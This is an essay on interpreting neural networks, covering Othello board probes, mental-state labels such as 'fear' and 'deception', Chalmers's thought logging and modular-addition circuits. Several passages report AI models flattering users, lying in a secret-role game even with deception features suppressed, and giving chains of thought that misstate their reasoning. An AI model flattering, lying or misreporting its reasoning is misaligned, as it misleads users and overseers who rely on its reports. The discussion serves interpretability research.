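To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Non-linear probes were wrong less than 2% of the time in the best layer, compared with about a quarter when trained on a network with random weights. The network therefore seemed to have a map of the board, but one that only non-linear probes could read accurately.

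The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color, and let the network continue. Its predictions mostly switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. It averaged about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 when they left the activations alone. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could reach.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs") were right more than 99% of the time in the later layers. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations, and the predictions changed at least as reliably as in the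 earlier experiment.

A little algebra shows why the first linear probes failed. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs. Let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose the activations contain m and t in separate directions. A linear probe for "black" computes

um + vt + c

for some fixed numbers u, v and c, and it has to be positive when the disc is black and negative when it is white. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), require u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), give c < 0 in the same way. No choice of numbers satisfies both. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can multiply m by t, which is a small calculation that the probe does and the network may never need.

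Later studies complicate this finding but don't overturn it. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others found that the network computes much of the board using many narrow rules about particular squares, rather than one general procedure for capturing discs. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. The same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave an Othello network a little more training so that it would write out the board. It often got discs wrong, but the incorrect board tended to allow the same next moves as the correct one.

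### What the "mine" state means

The network meets Harding's conditions about as well as any known case. The state for a square carries information about who holds it, later layers use that information, and when researchers make the state wrong, the network offers moves that would be legal only if it were right. But the theories of content give different answers about the state for one square, say C3:

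| Account | What the state means | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Causes or information | C3 holds a disc of the player to move | The list of moves carries the same information |
| Role in inference | Whatever can complete a capture from C3 | Any game with the same rules would fit |
| Structural resemblance | One point on a map of the board | The map also fits upside down |
| Selection by training | C3 is mine, since that helped predict moves | Perhaps only what matters for the next move |
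| Dennett | C3 is mine, if that predicts the network best | Nothing further |
| Searle | Nothing, apart from its readers | Which causal powers it lacks |

The upside-down map is a real possibility. If we turn an Othello board through 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same and every legal game is still legal, but C3 has moved to F6. In the random games used for training, only the symbols that people assigned distinguish the two squares. A follower of Searle could correctly say that the state is about C3 only because of this human convention. This only slightly weakens the other accounts, because C3 and F6 differ within the game only in which is which, leaving little for the network to miss.

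The causal account has a stranger problem because a program generated the games, so there were no boards or discs for the network's state to be causally linked to. If the state is about anything outside the network, it is about a position in an abstract game. Coelho Mollo and Millière's chain of testimony, which ends with someone handling uranium, has no obvious counterpart here.

Vafa's result bears most directly on teleosemantics. Training rewarded correct predictions of the next move, and a disc that affects no legal move now may still matter ten moves later. So there was some reason to track every disc, and the probes show that the network's internal state contains that information. Yet when the network learned something new, it seemed to rely more on which moves were legal than on the exact board. The best description of what training selected may lie somewhere between "this disc is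 mine" and "these moves are available".

### Was the better label discovered or chosen?

Li and colleagues chose "black" and "white" because those are the colors of the discs. The training data contained no colors, and the only difference in it between black and white was who moved first. The network's activations fit a different division better. Choosing the word "mine" could not have caused that result, and the probes might easily have shown that black and white fit better.

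The rules of the game give a reason to prefer the division into "mine" and "theirs", even if "better" only means "readable by a linear probe", a standard that researchers chose. A legal move needs a line of their discs with one of mine at the end, whichever color I am playing. A network that stored colors would have to combine them with whose turn it was before it could apply this rule. The new label describes what the later layers need, so it also explains why adding one vector is enough to change the moves.

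The old label was true, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but it didn't describe the form in which the network used the information. So researchers discovered the division between the two kinds of disc but chose the words for it. "Belonging to the player about to move" would have worked just as well and suggested less. "Mine" implies that the network takes a side and wants to win, but it learned from random legal moves and has no tendency to prefer good ones.

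## What does it show when the label is a word for a mental state?

Calling a disc "mine" only hints that somebody owns it. Labels such as "deception", "fear" and "desperation" imply more, because in ordinary use only something with a mind can deceive, be afraid or despair. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about such words long before anyone trained a language model.

### A thermostat's three beliefs

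John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that machines "as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". On his account, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right.

He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. Suppose the heating stays off in a freezing room because somebody has put a lamp under the thermostat. Saying "It thinks the room is warm" quickly explains the fault and correctly predicts that moving the lamp will help.

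McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He included the thermostat for much the same reason that mathematicians count zero as a number, even though nobody needs numbers to count nothing. He thought ascribing beliefs helps most with machines whose structure is poorly understood. A trained network fits that description far better than a thermostat does.

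Searle quoted McCarthy's sentence in 1980 and asked readers to take it literally. A real belief, he said, has a content, can be true or false, and can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. If a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs like that, he objected, then "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI can't explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He treated the claim that thermostats lack beliefs as one of the facts that any study of the mind has to start from, and didn't argue for it.

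The two men were partly addressing different questions, since McCarthy wanted to know when the word helps and Searle wanted to know what is there. But McCarthy's test is stricter than it looks, because the word gives much less information about a thermostat than about a person. A woman who believes that a room is too cold may fetch a sweater, close a window, complain, or change her mind when she sees a thermometer. If a thermostat "believes" it, the heating comes on. We can likewise ask how much of what we can infer about a person from the word "fear" also holds for a network with a feature labeled "fear".

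### Four things a "fear" feature might do

A researcher who finds a feature with this label could have found any of the following:

| What the feature may do | What would support this reading |
|---|---|
| Respond to text about fear | It fires on a dictionary entry for "fear", where nobody is afraid |
| Represent that a character is afraid | It fires when a character hears footsteps and starts to run, and changing it changes what she does next |
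| Shape the output as fear would | Turning it up makes the model more cautious in tasks that don't mention fear, and turning it down makes the model less cautious |
| Belong to a state of fear in the system | Threats to the system's own goals set it off, and it then persists and affects what the system notices, chooses and reports |

One feature may do several of these things. To show that it represents a character's fear, researchers also have to find out whose fear it is. If Anna is afraid of a dog and Ben isn't, the feature may fire on the passage even if nothing in the network connects the fear to Anna. A good test would be to find what makes that connection, switch it to Ben, and see whether Ben runs instead of Anna in the text the network generates.

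Frightened output doesn't show that the network itself feels fear, because a calm novelist can write terrified dialogue. Chatbots are a more complicated case because developers train the network to write the part of a particular assistant. If the network represents the assistant as afraid, it may write cautious answers, just as it makes a frightened character in a story run. The assistant's fear would then affect users, but it might not be a real feeling any more than the character's is.

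The label "deception" might also refer to a habit of the model's rather than something the model represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a "sycophancy" feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that one can flatter without having the concept of flattery. The feature may therefore mark only a habit. Likewise, a "deception" feature might fire on stories about liars, on users trying to trick the model, or on the model's own lies.

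Steering can't always separate these readings. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took directions that steer a small Google model toward a concept and checked whether they break down into autoencoder features for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers, the right feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. So a direction that makes a model write fearfully may have little to do with any feature called "fear". The autoencoder or its labels could also be at fault, but either way a change in behavior is weak evidence that the named concept caused it.

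### Does suppressing "deception" make a model honest?

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) drew a conclusion from features labelled with words for mental states. They first told models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what direct subjective experience there was, if any. They ran 50 trials on each of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the models claimed some experience in 66% to 100% of the trials.

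The researchers compared this with three other conditions, in which the models wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness, or were asked the question directly. Six of the models almost never claimed experience in these conditions. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which claimed it every time when asked without preparation.

To test whether the claims were role-play, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and autoencoder features from the company Goodfire. They picked features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features together, gave the model the instructions about focus, and asked whether it was subjectively conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

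The researchers reason that if the model were only playing a part when it claimed to have experiences, amplifying role-play should have produced more of these claims. Since it produced fewer, the results "taken at face value" imply that models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences. The researchers don't claim that any current model is conscious.

This inference depends almost entirely on the labels. If we apply McDermott's remedy for wishful mnemonics and call the features F1 to F6, the finding is that turning them down makes the model say yes and turning them up makes it say no. The effect is large, but it doesn't show which answer is honest.

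The researchers have some evidence for the labels that doesn't involve consciousness. They steered the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it did better with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. So the features affect accuracy. But someone who sincerely believes a myth gets the question wrong without deceiving anybody, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily dishonest. The comparison also doesn't show whether suppression made the model more accurate than usual or amplification made it less accurate.

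The features may instead represent that somebody is pretending, which could also explain the 96% and the 16%. After several paragraphs about focus focusing on itself, turning such a feature up might lead the model to treat the exercise as a pretense and drop it, and turning it down might have the opposite effect. The model would not be lying in either case. One of the six labels fits this explanation well, because it describes role-play that conceals an artificial nature. Turning that feature up made the model more likely to deny being conscious, whereas if it had made the model do what the label describes, the model should have hidden that it was a machine. The TruthfulQA result fits less well, since a model that is more sensitive to pretense should do better on trick questions.

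Berg and colleagues consider whether suppressing the features merely weakens the effect of training models to deny being conscious. Suppression made little difference to the model's output of violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages, which counts against a general weakening. Steering also produced no claims of experience in the three comparison conditions. This fits their view that the instructions about focus matter, but it also means that suppressing "deception" didn't reveal a hidden claim of experience in ordinary conversation.

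They themselves raise the most serious difficulty, which is that a model might imitate how people describe their inner lives without representing this as role-play. Suppressing role-play features then wouldn't stop its claims about its own inner life, even though those claims would be simulated.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested one label more directly, using the same model and Goodfire's features in a game where players have secret roles. Llama, playing the Slugmaster, falsely claimed to be a Snail. It kept lying whether the researchers turned a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up. Berg and colleagues had used a feature with the same label. The model may have other ways to lie, so this doesn't prove that the feature has nothing to do with lying. But if suppressing the feature doesn't stop a plain lie about a game, it is hard to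 trust the answers about consciousness that the model gives when the feature is suppressed.

A better experiment would choose the features by their effect on the model's answers. Researchers could ask questions that the model normally answers correctly, add a reason to lie to the prompt, and keep only the features whose suppression makes the answers correct again. They could then test how those features affect the model's claims to have experiences.

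### Emotion concepts in Claude

In a 2026 study of emotion concepts, Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of asking it about its feelings. InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) reports that they identified patterns of activation, which they call "emotion vectors", and examined how these influence behavior. According to the commentary *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, the patterns carry over from one context to another and causally influence what Claude says, what it prefers and how it behaves under pressure.

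We wouldn't expect a feature that only responded to words about fear to change what a model prefers. The findings therefore support the third reading in the table, that a feature shapes the output as fear would. The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behavior that are modeled on those of people influenced by an emotion and that arise from abstract representations the model has learned. They don't take these as proof of inner experience.

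The phrase "modeled on people" is compatible with the comparison to a novelist. A network that has learned how frightened people behave could use that knowledge to write the assistant's part, and the vector would still influence what the assistant does. To support the fourth reading, researchers would have to show that the state works much more like fear in an animal, for example that it arises from threats to the system itself and lasts after the threat has gone. Theories of emotion also disagree about whether fear needs a body. If a racing heart is part of fear, a pattern of activations can be at most another part of it.

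The study depends on its labels less than Berg's does. If a vector reliably makes a model behave badly under pressure, an engineer can watch for it whether it has a name or only a number. The names add predictions, for example that "fear" should lead to avoidance and "calm" should counteract it. If such predictions hold in situations other than those used to find the vectors, the labels pass McCarthy's test, at least for that part of what the words mean.

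Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, thinks the experiments suggest that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. The lab considers it debatable whether the experiments can teach us anything about emotion in brains. Its wording shows how easily one label leads to others, because people usually think of someone under psychiatric monitoring as a patient who suffers.

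### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even an accurate label for a concept leaves out most of what people want to know about a mind. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Representing "a war has started" also doesn't show that the network wants a war, just as a coffee feature doesn't show that it wants coffee.

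Chalmers therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which would explain a system by its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a tool records a system's attitudes as they occur. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log could also give the program's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it.

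No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, in a sense, that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are currently active. In a network, these would be in the activations, while inactive beliefs would be in the weights.

He finds that every current method falls short:

- **Editing facts.** Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then told people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the new fact would have managed both.
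- **Probes.** To train a probe for a belief, researchers need to know which statements are true. They can do this in a small invented world, and one group has even trained probes that work out which person goes with which country. It isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals, because researchers have no independent record of what a network wants.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** A separate feature for every possible proposition is out of the question, so researchers would have to find out how the network combines *Australia* and *hot* into "Australia is hot".
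- **Chains of thought.** A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that there may be no unique set of attitudes to record. Suppose a system takes a risk whenever its confidence of success, multiplied by how much it values success, exceeds the value it places on what it must give up. If it is 80% confident and values success at 10, it will give up anything it values below 8. The same is true if it is 40% confident and values success at 20, so its choices about this risk can't show which combination of belief and desire it has.

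More evidence may help. Researchers could offer the system other prizes for the same success, or look for a direction in its activations that tracks its confidence. Chalmers counts this kind of access as an advantage over interpreting people. The objection is that several sets of attitudes might still fit the behavior and the internal organization equally well. The log would then depend partly on the choices of whoever designed it. The paper concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or give up the idea that a system's attitudes are whichever ones the best interpretation assigns to it. This problem comes from the theories of content, and better instruments may not solve it.

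Chalmers answers the objection that a network can't believe anything because it has no mind by defining *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require one. In this sense even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Searle needn't object, because attributing these attitudes to a system doesn't imply that anything mental is going on. But then a log of generalized attitudes wouldn't show whether the system has any beliefs or desires of the kind that Searle thought thermostats lack.

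### Two mistakes, and what they could cost

Someone who sees a "deception" feature activate and concludes that the model is plotting is treating a component as if it had a mind. People who trust such labels may confide in a chatbot because it seems to feel for them, or accuse it of lying when it is summarizing a crime novel. They may also trust a model because its "deception" feature is inactive, which *The Secret Agenda* suggests would be a mistake.

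The opposite error is to ignore a vector on the grounds that it can't be fear. If a state makes a model cut corners when a task is going badly, people who rely on the model need to know that, whether or not the model feels anything. Pointing out that the model learned its emotional behavior from human writing doesn't settle much either. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that explaining a model's behavior by its origins poses a real challenge to bold claims about minds in language models, but isn't a decisive reason to reject all of them. The paper accepts attributions of beliefs and desires, in an undemanding sense, more readily than attributions of consciousness.

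For safety, ignoring a useful signal is probably the worse mistake. Deciding whether a system has *moral status*, meaning that it matters for its own sake, is different. Many philosophers think this depends on whether the system has experiences, and especially on whether any of them feel good or bad. Berg and colleagues point out that mistakes in either direction are serious, because people might waste concern on machines that feel nothing or create suffering on a vast scale without noticing.

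A label by itself should count as almost no evidence that the system has the mental state it names, though it can help researchers decide where to look. If a "pain" feature responded to harm to the system, changed its priorities for a long time afterwards, and caused its reports of pain, that would be relevant on any theory that ties feelings to such roles. It would also make the reports more credible than those of a model that had only been trained on text about pain. On Searle's view, the same evidence would show only that the system was running a program that imitates pain.

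Chalmers accepts that the step from computation to consciousness is harder than the step to generalized beliefs and would require a scientific theory of which processes give rise to experience. He also points out that if a later AI system had moral status, researchers might wrong it by reading its thoughts without its consent, though few people think that current systems have a right to privacy.

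## Can a symbolic description explain a network, and does it explain what the network means?

Chalmers's log would describe a network in terms of beliefs and goals. Other researchers describe networks in terms of variables and rules. Like Chalmers, they hope that a description people can read will explain a system they can't otherwise follow. Searle attacked a similar hope in 1980, when he argued that Schank's programs neither understood stories nor explained how people understand them.

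### Toilet paper and small stones

Searle's first reason is that the program runs in the room without producing any understanding. He adds that he understands a story when he reads it in English, and that nothing suggests he does so by following a program.

Searle also objects that almost anything can run a program. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If a program explained why a woman understands a story, then paper and stones running that program should understand it too, which Searle finds absurd. In his view, the program captures only the "formal shadow" of what happens in her brain.

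Someone who accepts all this can still think that formal descriptions explain a great deal. In an example of Putnam's, a square peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a square hole an inch wide, but not through a round hole of the same width. The shapes explain this, whether the peg is wood or steel. Even if symbols can only bring about the next step of a program, we are asking about those steps when we ask why a machine printed "2". Searle grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and we can explain those capacities without claiming that the machine understands anything.

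An explanation may therefore predict what a system does without describing how the system does it. Even an explanation that does both may not account for what the system's states are about.

### Nine plus five on a clock face

Suppose a small network has learned to add hours on a twelve-hour clock. Given 9 and 5, it outputs 2. The description "it adds, and starts again after 12" predicts all of the network's outputs, which is enough for many purposes. But it doesn't describe how the network computes them, since a table listing all 144 sums would give the same outputs.

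A second description is that the network combines rotations. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, and 60° is 2. This description predicts the same answers as the first, and also what researchers should find partway through the calculation.

A network would store each hour as a point on a circle, with the coordinates (cos A, sin A) for an angle A. It can combine two angles with these formulas:

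cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The hours 9 and 5 are the points (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5), and the formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by multiplying its coordinates by those of the new point and adding the products. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the rest score less.

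In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on this kind of sum, called *modular addition*, worked this way. The networks used several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, and combined the scores so that only the right answer scored well on every circle.

### A slice of pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this procedure the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and argued that some networks use a different one. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs. A transformer can do this with *attention*, the step that mixes information from different positions in its input. When the researchers kept attention the same for every input, the network still learned to add.

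They concluded that this network averages the two points. The average of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies in the direction of 7, halfway between them at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The average of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 30°, and doubling that also gives 60°. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the center of the circle. The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, hence the name *pizza algorithm*.

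The two algorithms give the correct answer different scores, because an average lies closer to the center when the inputs are further apart. These are the scores on a single circle:

| Sum | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hours 10 and 4 are opposite each other on a clock, so their average is the center. The average of 11 and 5 is also the center, but the first pair adds to 2 and the second to 4, so a pizza network with only this circle can't distinguish the two sums. The networks in the study added numbers on a circle of 59, where no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

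The scores also helped the researchers identify the algorithm. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Under the clock algorithm, the scores shouldn't depend on the distance between the inputs, and in a network with ordinary attention they didn't.

### What became of the clock

Later researchers revised both accounts. For the pizza account, Zhong and colleagues had tried every possible input to confirm that a layer doubles the angle, but they had not explained how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain this by treating the step as numerical integration, which approximates an integral by adding up many small pieces.

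*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) raised a more serious problem for the clock account. It examined networks at the stage where the two algorithms are supposed to differ, including two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The clock algorithm puts every combined point on the rim of the circle, whereas the pizza algorithm's averaging fills in the disc. The "clock" and "pizza" networks produced nearly identical discs. The paper concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The clock account had predicted the answers and held up when researchers removed parts of the network, but on this evidence it was wrong about an intermediate step.

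A more abstract description has held up better. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. The theorem can find where 14 falls on a 12-hour clock. Dividing 14 by 3 leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 14 by 4 also leaves 2, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. The networks combine less exact information in a similar way. Each circle gives more weight to a group of numbers near the right answer in that circle's own order, and the groups overlap at the answer.

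On this view, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out the same procedure, much as two search programs may store their lists differently. The description "it intersects rough clues" can be true even if "it combines rotations" is false. The rough-clues description also explains why the networks use several circles, which "it adds" does not.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The clock seems an even more natural guess here, because language models represent the months in a circle, but the model doesn't find the answer by turning halfway around it.

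To test this, they copied activations between questions about months and ordinary sums. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer questions about months with "February". Activations from the question about August made it complete sums with 14, or sometimes 114. The model can therefore distinguish 9 from 21 partway through, even though both give September as the answer. The addition relies on 28 units in one layer, and the same units also handle hours, weekdays and plain arithmetic.

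The model adds using circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. The researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the resulting month at the stage where the model combines August and six. That circle appeared several layers later.

This account also explains mistakes that "it adds months" does not. The model answered 82% of questions about months correctly when the number to be added was no more than 12, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. It also did poorly with larger numbers, such as when asked for the month twenty months after October. In 63% of tests on questions it had answered wrongly, its activations still contained the correct total (30 in the October example), so it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

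The account is probably incomplete. To steer the answer by adjusting the circles directly, the researchers had to exaggerate the adjustment about tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the model matter too.

### Getting the steps right

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the difference between predicting answers and describing a mechanism into a definition. An explanation has *behavioral faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that

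sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i

where xᵢ stands for the network's activations at that layer and sᵢ for what the explanation says they should be, over some specified range of inputs. For 9 + 5, both the clock and the pizza algorithm output 2. Before that, the clock algorithm requires the point (0.5, 0.87) and the pizza algorithm requires (−0.43, −0.25). Researchers can look at the network and see which is closer.

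Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs:

- *Model-level*: it explains the network itself, not the larger product built around it, which may include search tools or several models.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really there, not to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces the steps from input to output without leaving gaps.
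- *Falsifiable*: tests could show that it is wrong.

The description "It adds" fails the third condition. The pizza account also failed it until researchers worked out how the layer doubled the angle. The clock account meets the fourth condition, because later researchers tested it and found it wrong.

The definition of faithfulness assumes that we know how to translate an explanation into activations, but almost any program can be made to fit if the translation is free enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network contains one ideal explanation for researchers to extract. That is hard to accept without restrictions on the translation, because a six-unit network has hundreds of consistent readings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do accept that the best explanation for a person depends on which concepts she already has and what she wants to do. Someone who only needs to monitor a model may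 be satisfied with a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

### Twelve hours or twelve notes

An explanation could match every layer of a network perfectly and still not settle what the network's numbers mean. The twelve notes of the musical scale repeat in a circle, as the hours on a clock do. If the clock network's inputs were notes, the same rotations would give the second note as five semitones above the ninth. The mechanism therefore doesn't determine whether the numbers stand for hours or notes.

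The symbolic description doesn't even determine which number each symbol means. Suppose we read every symbol as five times its usual value, starting again after 12. The symbol "9" still means 9, because 45 is three twelves plus 9, but "5" now means 1 and "2" means 10. The network's answer to "9 + 5" now means 9 + 1 = 10, which is correct, as is every other sum it has learned. On this reading, an hour is a turn of 150°, not 30°. Real networks also use circles on which consecutive numbers aren't next to each other. On one circle in the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart.

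The months in Llama are harder to reinterpret, because the model has also learned to associate August with harvests and school holidays. Whether such connections are enough to make a state mean August depends on the theory of content we accept, and we can't determine it from the account of how the model adds.

### Rules that are nearly right

Smolensky thought that symbolic rules could only approximate what a network does, and that the exact account is at the level of its units and connections. He compared the rules to Newton's mechanics, which works very well for planets even though the exact laws of matter are those of quantum physics. In his example, a network answers questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, it behaves as if Ohm's law were written down inside it. With less time or an inconsistent problem, it still gives a sensible answer,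 which the law alone wouldn't predict.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is around 92, while another uses the last digits to determine that it must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it got there, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and then adding the tens. That is a good symbolic description of addition, but it isn't how the model did it.

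Smolensky's comparison with physics can also be used to defend symbolic descriptions. Nobody calculates a planet's path from quantum mechanics, and Newton's laws surely explain why it moves as it does. An approximate rule can be a good explanation if we know roughly how large its errors are and where they occur, and we know a fair amount about both in the case of Llama and the months.

### Knowledge with no part to name

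Some of what a system knows may not be located in any component. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". That is useful to know when playing against the program, but nothing in the program corresponded to that sentence. The habit came from other rules working together. Philosophers call such knowledge *tacit*, as opposed to *explicitly* stored knowledge.

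Some knowledge has to be tacit. A system that looks up a rule must also be able to apply it, and if applying it always required looking up another rule, the lookups would never end. The clock network, for example, never uses a rule such as "if the total is more than 12, subtract 12", because a full turn leads back to the start. Llama, by contrast, explicitly represents the total of 14 and then converts it.

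This limits what anyone can conclude from a catalog of features. A chess network might have a habit of bringing its queen out early even if we searched for a feature with that label and found none. Goals could work this way too. A bacterium survives through many separate chemical responses, and no part of it needs to represent survival. Conversely, a component could have a definite job but no meaning that we could find by looking at inputs and outputs. For example, a counter of how often a step has been repeated would be very hard to label from the texts that activate it.

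Tacit knowledge can still be explained. We could show how the chess program's other rules lead it to move its queen, then change one of them to see whether the habit disappears. But the explanation would not include a component named after the habit.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability is too ambitious. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they argue, we could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule.

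This argument is strong against a short account of an entire model, but much weaker against a short account of one skill. The explanation of how Llama adds months fits in a paragraph, and nobody claims that it covers the rest of what Llama does. A complete account might consist of many such paragraphs, possibly too many for anyone to read. This is consistent with Lindsey's report that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

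Their more worrying point is that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones and the first that a summary omits. But a description of a mechanism can preserve exceptions that a description of behavior loses. For example, we can predict the problem with 10 + 4 from the pizza account before anyone has tried the sum, but not from "it adds." A description of a mechanism would still omit exceptions that don't follow from any general mechanism.

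AI Frontiers also lists disappointing results. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start by finding patterns across many units that correspond to large traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This may well be a better way to control a model, but it relies even more on human words. A pattern called "honesty" raises the same questions as a feature called "deception", and there would be no account of the mechanism to check the name against.

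### A word of its own

The vocabulary may also be a problem. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. When researchers found a unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways. McDermott's G0034 had a similar purpose, but a word like "sentiment-M" can also be used in sentences.

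Hewitt and colleagues don't think that machine concepts have to remain foreign to us. In an earlier study, researchers extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and taught some of them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that a long description in ordinary English wouldn't work as well as a single word. We could describe a house every time instead of saying "house", but then it would be hard to talk about houseboats.

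Researchers can add a new word to a language model by giving it an extra vector to use as input in place of a word. They train only that vector, on examples of the chosen concept, and keep all the other weights fixed. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then prompted the models to define them. One model's definition of the word for incorrect answers was a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check such definitions, the researchers replaced the word in the prompt with its definition and tested whether the model behaved the same way.

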